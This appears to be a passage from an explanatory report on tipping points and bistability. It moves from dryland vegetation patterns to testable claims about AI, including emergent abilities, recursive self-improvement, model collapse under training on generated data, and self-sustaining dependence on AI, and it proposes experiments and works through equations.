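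Close to the fold, a small clump of extra plants grows at a rate of M if it can keep drawing on the surrounding water, while a local water shortage fades at a rate of 2. Patterns form before the fold if water spreads more than 2/M times as fast as plants do (about 4.4 times for M = 0.45). The dryland study that Rietkerk and colleagues cite used a ratio of 500, so its even plant cover breaks up into patterns well before it would collapse.

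This condition only shows that patterns begin to form, not that they last. Staal and Doelman (2025), in *The evasion of tipping*, analysed what happens next when the two thresholds are close together. Let h be the strength of the pattern, u the average state, and R the environmental stress, scaled so that patterns begin at R = 0 and the fold is at R = 1. For a steady pattern with its most favoured spacing, their equations reduce to:

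h(1 − u) = 0

1 − R − u² + βh² = 0

Without a pattern, h = 0 and u² = 1 − R, which has no solution once R exceeds 1. With a pattern, u = 1 and βh² = R. If β is positive, this has a solution at every positive R, including values beyond the fold, because the pattern supports the average state. If β is negative, there is no solution, so no weak pattern can replace the even cover. In one of their simulations with a negative β, the first patterns set off a collapse before the fold. They derived a formula for β that can be applied to other models, but did not rigorously prove that the approximation is valid.

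van der Voort, Baudena and colleagues (2025), in *Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions*, found both outcomes in a single model of trees and grass in dry savannas. With some parameter values, clumps of trees survived conditions in which the same model without space lost all its trees. With others, treeless patches appeared and grew until only grassland remained, under conditions in which the model without space kept its trees. That collapse usually took several decades, compared with a few years for a collapse at the fold. They found no simple rule for which outcome to expect, and in this model even strong patterns that start abruptly can prevent collapse.

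*Curvature and confinement* (2026) models dryland vegetation patterns on sloping, undulating terrain. These patterns also persist in conditions where an even cover would collapse, and the range of conditions in which they are stable shifts roughly in proportion to the height of the undulations.

The field evidence comes mainly from satellite images of dry savannas in Africa. Rietkerk and colleagues report that vegetation patterns with different spacings occur side by side under similar conditions, and that their spacing has stayed the same for decades while the environment changed. Both observations fit models in which many patterns are stable at the same rainfall. Rietkerk and colleagues also note that real mussel beds, peatlands and seagrass meadows form patterns, although simple models that leave out space predict that each of these ecosystems will tip.

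None of this directly shows that a pattern has prevented a collapse, because the rainfall at which an even plant cover would have collapsed is a model estimate. A field experiment could reduce the water supply to patterned plots and evenly replanted plots, and compare the results. The plots would have to be large enough to contain several stripes or clumps.

Soil differences can also produce patterns that look like the result of feedbacks. In the Serengeti-Mara savanna, one team found that grassland declined rapidly from drier to wetter areas, with spatial warning signals that seemed to show falling resilience. But when Nijp and colleagues compared the vegetation with a soil map, they found that forest largely followed the clay soils of the valleys and the loamy soils of the uplands.

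Even where patterns protect an ecosystem, the protection has limits. In the dryland model, no arrangement of plants survives without rain (A = 0). The area must also be large enough for a pattern to form, which may be why small, shallow lakes are better candidates for tipping as a whole. People can also remove the protection, for example by trawling the seabed or replanting dry land evenly.

### Choosing the scale of a test

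A gradual change across a whole landscape does not rule out bistability in its patches. To test for bistability, researchers have to follow individual patches and measure the driver at each one. Coarse satellite data are a poor substitute because averaging over large squares can hide both spatial patterns and the boundaries between states.

It is just as risky to make the opposite inference, that a whole system will tip because its parts are bistable. The experiments at Moorea support two stable states in parts of the lagoon, but they do not establish whether the lagoon would change all at once, one patch at a time, or as a front moves across it. Repeatedly mapping the edges between coral and seaweed would help, particularly if researchers also measured grazing on both sides. Comparing clearings of several sizes would also help, since the front model predicts that those above the critical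 size will keep growing if the new state is the one that advances.

The scale also determines how much isolation a test needs. Isolation is a flaw if it keeps out species that belong to the system under study. But a test of whether a small patch has two stable states of its own needs some isolation, because neighbouring patches can otherwise determine its state. An experimenter therefore has to choose whether to test the patch or the landscape before deciding what to let in.

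## Which claims about AI tipping points are specific enough to test?

Anyone testing a claim about an AI tipping point also has to choose what to test, because people use the term for anything from a single chatbot reply to a whole society.

"Tipping point" sometimes just means an urgent moment. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, TIME magazine's September cover story, wrote about the alarm among AI researchers after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The phrase can also mean rapid adoption. *Deep Shift*, a 2015 World Economic Forum survey, asked when various technological "tipping points" would arrive, including AI performing 30% of corporate audits.

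Other writers mean a jump in what AI can do. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that appear in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but not in smaller ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", runaway self-improvement that would begin once machines could design better machines. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, use "tipping" for a switch to harmful, misleading or repetitive text within one conversation. Still others mean a lasting change in society, such as a gradual loss of human influence (see "Can a tipping claim about a whole civilization be tested?").

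### Does loose use of the term matter?

According to IAI's *Tipping points and the Earth's system*, the phrase "tipping point" first appeared in social science in 1957 and reached climate science after Malcolm Gladwell popularised it in a 2000 book. By 2018, Manjana Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues had counted 23 features in researchers' definitions, in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*. Milkoreit criticised overuse of the term in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023). One concern is that some supposed tipping points bring only temporary or local change.

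Thresholds are often vague too. Otto and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050*, asked experts to suggest parts of society that could tip. For most suggestions, the experts described the threshold in words and gave no number. The article also cites cases in which a technology took over after reaching 17 to 20% of a market.

A market share like that need not be a threshold. The simplest model of how a product spreads is:

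dn/dt = rn(1 − n)

Here n is the share of people who use the product and r is how fast it spreads. n follows an S-shaped curve up to 1 from any starting share above zero. The dynamics don't change at 17%, and zero use is never stable.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), try to define "tipping point" more strictly by requiring self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. They exclude smartphone adoption because it lacked a sharp threshold, but include electric cars, using an S-curve as the evidence of a threshold. Smartphone adoption could presumably have qualified on the same evidence.

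The case for using "tipping point" loosely is that a metaphor can draw attention to a danger before anyone can measure it. *Tipping points ahead?* notes that climate researchers have used the possibility of abrupt change to argue for acting quickly. Abrams and colleagues add that people make most decisions with imprecise information. This seems a fair defence of TIME's headline, since readers don't need a measured threshold to take researchers' warnings seriously.

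But the tipping point metaphor can also suggest that little will happen before the threshold and that nobody can undo what happens after it. Both claims need evidence beyond the metaphor, and someone who assumes they are true may relax too early or give up too soon.

### A checklist for AI claims

The ecological criteria suggest seven things that a testable claim should specify:

1. The state variable, and how to measure it.
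2. The driver, and how someone could reverse it.
3. The positive feedback.
4. What limits the feedback in each state. Something has to keep the low state low, and something has to stop the high state from growing forever.
5. The turnover time. For a company this might be the time it takes to replace its staff, and for a chatbot the time it takes for new text to replace everything it is responding to.
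6. The comparison units, such as similar firms or copies of one model.
7. An observation that would refute the claim.

*A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (2025) describes what holds a new technology in place on both sides of a tipping point. Balancing feedbacks keep it in its niche at first, and infrastructure, standards and regulations can lock it in later.

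The table gives a plausible version of each AI claim, since the original often leaves out several of these details.

| Use of "tipping point" | State variable and driver | Feedback and its limits | Turnover and comparison units | What would refute two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent moment | None named | None named | None named | Nothing, since the phrase is a call to act |
| Rapid adoption | Share of firms using AI; its price | Users attract more users and tools; old habits limit it at first, the number of firms later | Time to replace staff and software; similar firms | Use returns to its old level when the old price does |
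| Jump in ability | Test score; computation used in training | Usually none claimed | No obvious turnover; models that differ only in training | The score goes back through the same values when training is reduced |
| Self-improvement | Rate of AI progress; staff and computing power | Better AI speeds up research; computing power, data and people limit it | One generation of models; similar laboratories | Progress returns to its old rate when staff and computing power do |
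| Switch in a conversation | Which kind of text the model favours; the prompt | Each output becomes part of the next input; nobody has shown what limits it | Time to replace the text; copies of one conversation | The old kind of text returns after the prompt does |
| Lasting change in society | Human influence, if someone can measure it; use of AI | Depends on the claim | Possibly a human generation; similar countries | Influence returns when use of AI falls |

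The conversation claim is the most specific of the six. Huo and Johnson represent a model's internal state as a point in a many-dimensional space. They calculate whether the point lies toward typical desirable or undesirable text, and predict a switch when the balance crosses zero. In seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, this rule correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Huo and Johnson caution that the two outcomes were not equally common, which makes the score less impressive.

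This tests when the output switches, but not whether it stays switched. In their theory some outputs alternate between the two kinds of text. A test for non-recovery would be cheap: put a harmful passage into many copies of a conversation, remove it after a few replies, and continue until new text has replaced the old. Replies that stayed harmful would suggest a second stable state. (Few lake managers have a thousand copies of the same lake.)

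### Sudden jumps in ability

The way a test is scored can make progress look like a jump. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it does all of them correctly. If the model has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like almost no progress followed by a sudden jump.

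Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score can explain many reported jumps in ability. When they gave the GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the models improved smoothly. They also made ordinary progress in image-processing networks look sudden by using an all-or-nothing score.

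Later work found that changing the score does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their text prediction passed a certain level, even when the researchers used smoother scores. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as the right one.

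An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one for users when a nearly correct result, such as a bank transfer with one wrong digit, is of little use to them. But a jump in scores, whether real or artificial, is not evidence of two stable states. Comparing separate models of different sizes cannot reveal hysteresis, just as comparing separate tanks with different nutrient levels cannot. These claims also rarely include a feedback in which the ability affects the amount of training, and without one they can show at most a steep response.

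### Self-improvement as a feedback

Self-improvement does include a feedback, since better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make better AI. A simple version is:

dA/dt = A^φ

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and φ is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0.5, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is 1, A grows exponentially. If φ is 2 and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. All three cases have positive feedback, but none has a stable state with A above zero.

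The value φ = 1 is therefore an important threshold but not a fold. If A stayed high after a company cut its research budget, that would not be evidence of a second stable state, because researchers do not forget their algorithms when funding falls. The rate of progress is a better state variable than A.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI research is to this threshold. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

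- The return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
- The response of AI capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.
- The increase in research effort from one more point on that index, which nobody has measured well.

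The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. They think even the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

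This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, below their 9% estimate. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI, another AI company, reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of these numbers, but their uncertainty is much larger than the margin.

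In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Even then, AI progress might not accelerate if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%.

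An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training a model has two steps and AI can improve only one of them. If both steps use the same amount of computing power at first, reducing that step's use to zero cuts the total by half. Efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. On a graph it could look like a move between two stable states, even though efficiency levelled off only because one source of improvement ran out.

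The direct test would be to hold a laboratory's staff and computing power fixed and see whether its progress sped up, but no company is likely to volunteer for this. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### A universal claim about collapse

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, December 2025, revised March 2026) makes the much broader claim that AI models trained on their own output (see "Is model collapse a tipping point?"), populations under natural selection and rigid economic institutions can all lose diversity abruptly, irreversibly and without warning.

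They measure diversity as entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. In their main model, the probability p of each option changes at each step to:

(1 − β)p^α / Σp^α + β/N

The sum runs over all N options. The driver α sets how strongly common options gain at the expense of rare ones, and β is the share of new variety. An even mix is stable while α is below 1/(1 − β), and one option takes over when α is above it. In the paper's main example, N = 50 and β = 0.003, so the threshold is 1.003.

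The collapse in this equation is reversible. At α = 1, an option with probability p among N options moves to 0.997p + 0.003/N, so every departure from an even mix shrinks by 0.3% a step. Diversity returns from any starting point, but slowly, with half of a departure remaining after about 230 steps. The model has hysteresis, but the state with one dominant option disappears once α falls to about 1.0013. The two switching points therefore differ by less than 0.2%. Truong and Truong report a large "hysteresis gap", but they are referring to the drop in entropy, which measures the size of the jump rather than the difference between the switching points.

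The equation also predicts critical slowing down, a warning sign that Truong and Truong say is absent. A small departure from an even mix keeps a fraction (1 − β)α of its size at each step. With β = 0.003, that fraction is about half at α = 0.5, 90% at α = 0.9 and 99.7% at α = 1.

Their experiments used a two-layer language model with a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, or units of text. By raising and lowering the feedback, they found two states when it was between 97% and 100% of the threshold, which is some evidence of bistability in this small model. It is weaker evidence about whether a useful AI would fail, because every token is equally likely in the theory's "healthy" state, and a chatbot in that state would write gibberish.

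Truong and Truong did not measure α or β for economies. They chose values to match an existing account of which countries had stagnated, so the match cannot count as a successful prediction. They suggest estimating the values from how often new firms enter an industry and how concentrated its market is. This could test the theory if researchers made the estimates before looking at which economies had stagnated.

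## Is model collapse a tipping point?

Truong and Truong's main AI example is model collapse, the loss of diversity or accuracy in generative models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It is also the AI claim that has been studied in the most experiments. Those experiments show that such models can get steadily worse, but not that models trained under the same rule, with the same share of real data, could settle into either of two states.

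### The simplest loop

Draw n numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Fit a new bell curve to them, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the curve that makes the data most probable, slightly underestimates the variance on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean. The expected variance therefore shrinks by the same factor each round:

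expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with an unbiased estimate. Random gains and losses in variance multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The average variance over many runs stays at its original value, but only because it grows very large in a few runs while shrinking in most.

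Once the variance reaches zero, every new number is the same and the loop can never leave that state, which mathematicians call absorbing. The loop has no second stable state, because nothing pulls the variance back toward its original value. It also has no border between basins, since the variance drifts toward zero at the same relative rate whether 90% or 10% of it is left.

The same thing happens with words. A word that happens not to appear in one round's sample never returns, and eventually only one word remains. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. Ten copies of the loop might therefore end on ten different words, which looks a little like random divergence, but every copy loses its diversity and none settles into a healthy mix. Rare words disappear first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found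 that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

Real data change this. Suppose that a share r of each round's n numbers comes fresh from the original distribution. The expected variance, as a fraction of the original, then settles at:

V = kr / (1 − k(1 − r)), where k = 1 − 1/(n(2 − r))

| Real numbers per round (of 100) | Variance settles at |
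|---|---|
| 50 | 99% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 0 | 0% |

The response is steep but monostable, because each share of real data has only one resting variance. Removing the last real number in a hundred lowers that variance from two-thirds of the original to zero. The collapse is also reversible. If a fully collapsed loop starts to receive ten real numbers a round, its variance averages about 85% of the original after ten rounds. Recovery is slow when real data are scarce, because the gap between the variance and its resting value shrinks each round by only about r, the share of real data. Half of the gap closes in about 7 rounds at 10% real data, but in about 69 rounds at 1%.

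### Replacing the data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later model trained on text that its predecessor had generated. With no real text retained, these models did worse, losing "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but still predicted the text much better than OPT-125m had before this training.

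When the researchers included a random 10% of the real text in every round, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference. In both versions, collapse meant new errors as well as lost variety. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced.

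Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers usually keep old data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and compared results when each round's generated stories either replaced the existing stories or were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even those were synthetic. The table gives the loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

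| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data kept | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, generating more predictable text | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

A growing data set gives a model more to train on, so they also trained GPT-2 on purely generated sets that grew at the same rate. Its loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4, so the amount of data does not explain the benefit of keeping the original data.

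They then analysed a linear model, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others. If its error in the first round is c, the error after t rounds is:

- data replaced: c × t
- purely generated data, growing each round: c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)
- data kept: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

After 100 rounds, these come to 100c, about 5.2c and about 1.6c. The last sum never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.64c, however long the loop runs. Each new batch adds noise, but batch t makes up only 1/t of the data, so it adds only c/t² to the squared error.

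"Avoids collapse" overstates some of their other results. Image models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse when the data accumulated, and they stopped generating details such as glasses. They could still reconstruct glasses in photographs they were given, so they had not lost the ability to render them.

Quentin Bertrand and colleagues had already studied loops with a fixed share of real data, in *On the stability of iterative retraining of generative models on their own data* (2023). According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary, the loop does not collapse if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data is large enough. This result covers only loops that start near the healthy state. It does not show where a loop with a bad first model would end up, so it neither supports nor excludes a second stable state.

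### Disputes since 2025

Part of the disagreement about these results is over what "model collapse" means, as the title *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) suggests. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and errors that each model passes on and amplifies. The face models could count as collapsed under the second meaning even if their error had a limit. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) studies another change, in which models start reproducing their training examples instead of producing new output.

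A much stricter standard is that models must keep improving as their data grow. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt this improvement. This is consistent with the bound in the linear model, since a loop's error can stay bounded even if more data do not reduce it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on accumulated real and generated data can be worse than one trained on the real data alone.

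Researchers also disagree about which mixtures are realistic. Training each model on all the accumulated data would require ever more computing power, so one variant keeps the growing pool but trains each model on a sample from it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that the error levels off in this variant too, and that long-term robustness may require fresh real data in every round. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may weaken in realistic training, according to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026). Training on generated data need not degrade a model. In a simple network model described in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners settle on a structured data set, though the result may not carry over to more complex networks.

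None of these positions requires two stable states. A proof that 0.1% synthetic data stops improvement could at most establish a very sensitive response.

### Has anyone tried to reverse it?

In ecological terms, the state variable is the distribution of a model's output and the driver is the share of real data. Shumailov and colleagues call the defects "irreversible", but in their language-model experiments they fixed the share of real data at either 0% or 10% and never raised it after a collapse. Xie and Hu (2026) call recovery "nearly impossible" in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, but cite no recovery experiment.

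Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not reverse the driver either. They did vary how long the first model trained, which resembles a test for divergence, and later rounds followed the same pattern. But they did this to check whether a poor first model explained the damage from replacing data. When data are replaced, every loop should degrade, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a second state.

Truong and Truong came closest to showing a tipping point when they found two states in their small network. However, instead of changing the share of outside data, they changed the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour likely words when it is low. They also say that adding data after a collapse fails because the system is trapped, but they cite no experiment that tried it. Their account of Shumailov's results assumes temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9, whereas Shumailov's *Nature* paper describes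 beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations.

Their equation does give a reason to run the missing test. Low temperature makes common words even more common, a feedback that the simplest loop lacks. In the equation, the feedback α equals one divided by the temperature, and β is the share of outside data. With 50 tokens and a temperature of 0.9, an even mix of tokens is stable only if β is above 10%, but a state with one dominant token persists until β reaches about 21%. The equation is therefore bistable between 10% and 21%, and a developer who let the share fall to 9% would have to more than double it to restore the even mix.

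That is a much wider gap than in their main example, which used an outside share of only 0.3%. The figures are not estimates for real language models, because the equation's outside data contain all tokens in equal proportions, unlike real text. GPT-2's results at a temperature of 0.3 also suggest that real models need less outside data than the equation implies. Its loss had fallen slightly by round 4, even though only a quarter of the accumulated stories were originals. Four rounds may be too few to reveal a problem, though.

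### Memory in the data and memory in the weights

Whether recovery is possible depends on what carries over from one round to the next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each language model from scratch, so it could inherit a defect only through its training data. If they had trained a new model on the original stories after ten bad rounds, they would have repeated round 1. Collapse in such a loop is permanent only if nobody kept the original data. Even then, it would not be evidence of a second stable state, just as a closed tank's failure to recover is not.

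Recovery can still be slow when data accumulate. After 100 rounds of equal-sized batches, real data make up 1% of the pool, and raising that share to 50% without deleting anything would take 98 new batches of real data. A model trained on that pool would lag far behind any change in the new data, which could easily look like hysteresis. The share of real data also doesn't determine the outcome by itself. In the linear model, the error at round 100 is only 1.6c despite the 1% share, because the older generated batches are still fairly accurate. An experimenter has to hold the whole data rule constant, including which models supply the generated data.

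In continued training, the next model starts from the previous one's weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, so damage can persist even if every new document is real. Shumailov and colleagues used an intermediate arrangement in which each training cycle started from a pre-trained model. Its weights retained what it had learned from earlier text, which may have limited the damage. The turnover time is one round when developers discard both weights and data, but nobody knows how many rounds of continued training it takes for old weights to stop affecting the model.

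### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could train a new 9-million-parameter GPT-2 in each round, using a fixed-size mix of fresh human-written text and text generated by the previous model. The human-written share would fall from 50% to 20%, 10%, 5% and then zero, stay at zero for 20 rounds, and rise back through the same values.

Based on the simplest loop, each step should last 3/r rounds, after which less than 5% of a departure should remain. That is 6 rounds at r = 50%, 15 at 20%, 30 at 10% and 60 at 5%. One pass down and up would take 242 rounds, so ten replicates would take 2,420 training runs. Repeating the experiment with every step twice as long would then separate hysteresis from lag. Researchers should run both versions at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.9, since the equation predicts a gap only at 0.9.

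They should also start ten diverse and ten collapsed models in the middle of the predicted range, at 15% real data and a temperature of 0.9. Running a parallel version that carries the weights over would show whether any hysteresis comes from the weights.

The results would support bistability if a gap between the two paths remained when the steps were twice as long, and if the models that started diverse and those that started collapsed ended in separate groups. They would count against it if loss on real text and variety of output were the same on the way down and on the way up, within the spread of the replicates, and if all twenty models converged. Even then, a larger model or more finely spaced shares of real text might give a different result.

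Outside the laboratory, the driver is hard to measure. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the collapse studies it reviews offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that even developers who keep generated text out of their data can end up with the work of people whose habits AI has changed.

### When people decide whether to use AI

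Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, add people's choices to the loop. In their model, two people produce something together and share the benefit. Each can do the work personally, leave it to AI, or do nothing, and people tend to copy whoever does better. Human work costs c_h and AI work costs less, c_a. The quality of human work is b, while the quality of AI work falls as the share of people using AI, x, rises:

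a = b − mx

The strength of model collapse is m. A person who switches from human to AI work saves c_h − c_a but bears half of the drop in quality, (b − a)/2. The partner bears the other half and saves nothing.

In one of the model's examples, b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2, where m is how strongly AI use degrades quality. AI use spreads until the saving of 0.5 equals the user's share of the lost quality, which happens when half the population uses AI. Average welfare is then 2.25, compared with 2.5 without AI. With m = 0.4, everyone uses AI and welfare rises to 2.6. Whether AI use raises or lowers welfare therefore depends on m, which is assumed rather than measured. If keeping real data works as well as it did for the language models, m could be small. The model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work.

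The loss does not come from bistability. Exactly one outcome is stable for each set of values, because the feedback is negative. More use makes AI worse, which discourages further use. Baumann and colleagues write that the dynamic "prevents return to purely human work", but in the model this holds only while AI remains available and cheap. If AI disappeared, people in this example would go back to working for themselves and welfare would return to 2.5.

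The model also makes quality depend only on current use, so it leaves out any lasting effect of past use on the data or the weights. If quality followed use with a delay, the system would return to equilibrium more slowly, but it would not gain a second equilibrium. A different quality curve might add one. If AI were poor when few people used it and improved at first as users supplied feedback, both low and high use could be stable. The proof of a welfare loss allows nonlinear quality curves, but it concerns a given mix of human and AI work and does not rule out other stable outcomes.

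Habits can make the loss larger. Baumann and colleagues also consider people who divide their time between routine work, where AI helps, and creative work, where it does harm, and who must treat both the same way. In their example, the loss from having AI is 0.12 if all the work is creative. It grows to 0.75 when routine work takes up about 56% of people's time and everyone uses AI for everything. Without AI, people would stop working altogether once routine work exceeded 62.5% of their time, and welfare would drop abruptly from 1.5 to zero, so AI is a benefit above that share. The drop has no hysteresis, because each division of time allows only one stable outcome.

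They checked weaker habits, in which people incur a penalty for treating the two tasks differently, by running the equations numerically to a steady state. They did not report comparisons of different starting mixes at the same penalty, so it is unclear whether moderate habits could hold a population in either of two states. Repeating the runs from several starting mixes would be an easy way to check. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) does find two stable states once people who rely on AI also lose skill (see "How could dependence on AI become self-sustaining?").

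## How could dependence on AI become self-sustaining?

Dependence on AI could sustain itself through lost practice. Suppose a translator lets AI write all her first drafts. She practises less, her own translations get worse, and working without AI becomes less rewarding, so she uses it more. If colleagues see her finishing early and copy her, the same thing can happen to a whole profession.

Every step in this loop is plausible, but a positive feedback can be too weak to create a second stable state. The argument that this one is strong enough relies mostly on mathematical models, which differ on how wide the hysteresis is and whether people can regain lost skills.

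### Lost skill against lost originality

Frigerio and colleagues model a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. The payoffs are:

working alone: b_h × s

using AI: b_a − c × x

Here s is a person's skill without AI, and b_h is the payoff a fully skilled person (s = 1) gets without it. b_a is the basic benefit of using AI, and x is the share of people who use it. AI users tend to produce similar work, which is worth less where originality matters, so their payoff is lower by c × x.

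Skill moves toward 1 while a person works alone, and toward a lower level, η, while the person uses AI:

working alone: ds/dt = ε(1 − s)

using AI: ds/dt = ε(η − s)

From time to time, each person looks at someone else chosen at random. If the other person works differently, the chance of copying them is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much higher the other person's payoff is and β is how strongly people respond to that difference. When payoffs are equal, the chance is one half, so people often switch without gaining anything. They copy a way of working but not the skill behind it, so a beginner who copies an expert may do badly. People also occasionally switch at random, at a rate m.

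The simplest version assumes that people who work alone have the same average skill as everyone else. Two equations then describe the population:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − cx − b_h s) + m(1 − 2x)

ds/dt = ε(1 − (1 − η)x − s)

Once skill has settled, s = 1 − (1 − η)x. AI then pays more than working alone by b_a − b_h + Γx, where:

Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

The term b_h(1 − η) is the value of the skill that constant AI use destroys, and c is the loss from similarity. Each new user makes AI more attractive compared with working alone if Γ is positive, and less attractive if Γ is negative, in which case use settles at a single level.

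Random switching makes the condition slightly stricter. Setting dx/dt to zero gives the benefit at which each level of use can persist:

b_a = b_h − Γx − m/x + m/(1 − x)

Two stable levels of use can exist at the same b_a only if this curve slopes downward somewhere, which requires Γ to exceed m/x² + m/(1 − x)² at some x. That sum is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8m, so the population is bistable at some level of benefit if Γ > 8m.

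In the main example, b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75 and 8m is only 0.016. At a benefit of 0.6, either about 0.5% or about 99% of people use AI. The outcome depends on skill as well as current use. If half the population uses AI, use falls when average skill is 0.9 and rises when it is 0.2.

If the benefit of AI rises slowly, use stays low until the benefit reaches 0.925, then jumps to nearly everyone. If the benefit later falls, people return to working alone only at 0.325. AI use can therefore become widespread while AI is still worth less than a fully skilled person's work, and it stays widespread until AI is worth about a third as much as that work. At the upper jump, the average payoff falls from about 0.95 to 0.68, because nearly everyone now bears the full penalty for similarity and no longer has the skill to do better alone.

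These values are illustrative and do not come from data, but the condition shows why it would be worth measuring how much skill constant AI users keep. With the other values unchanged, the hysteresis disappears if they keep more than about 73% of full skill. The condition also assumes that the penalty for similarity rises in proportion to use. Frigerio and colleagues find that if it rises faster or more slowly, a population can tip into or out of partial use even when Γ is zero or negative.

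### When each person has their own skill

People who still work without AI stay in practice, so they are usually more skilled than the average person in a population with many AI users. An AI user who compares payoffs with one of them sees the benefit of that practice, which weakens the feedback that sustains dependence.

The size of the effect depends on ρ, the rate at which skill adapts divided by the rate at which people switch. If people switch often, everyone has a similar mix of practice and disuse, and ρ is small. If they stick with one way of working, the two groups drift apart. The approximate condition for bistability becomes:

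b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

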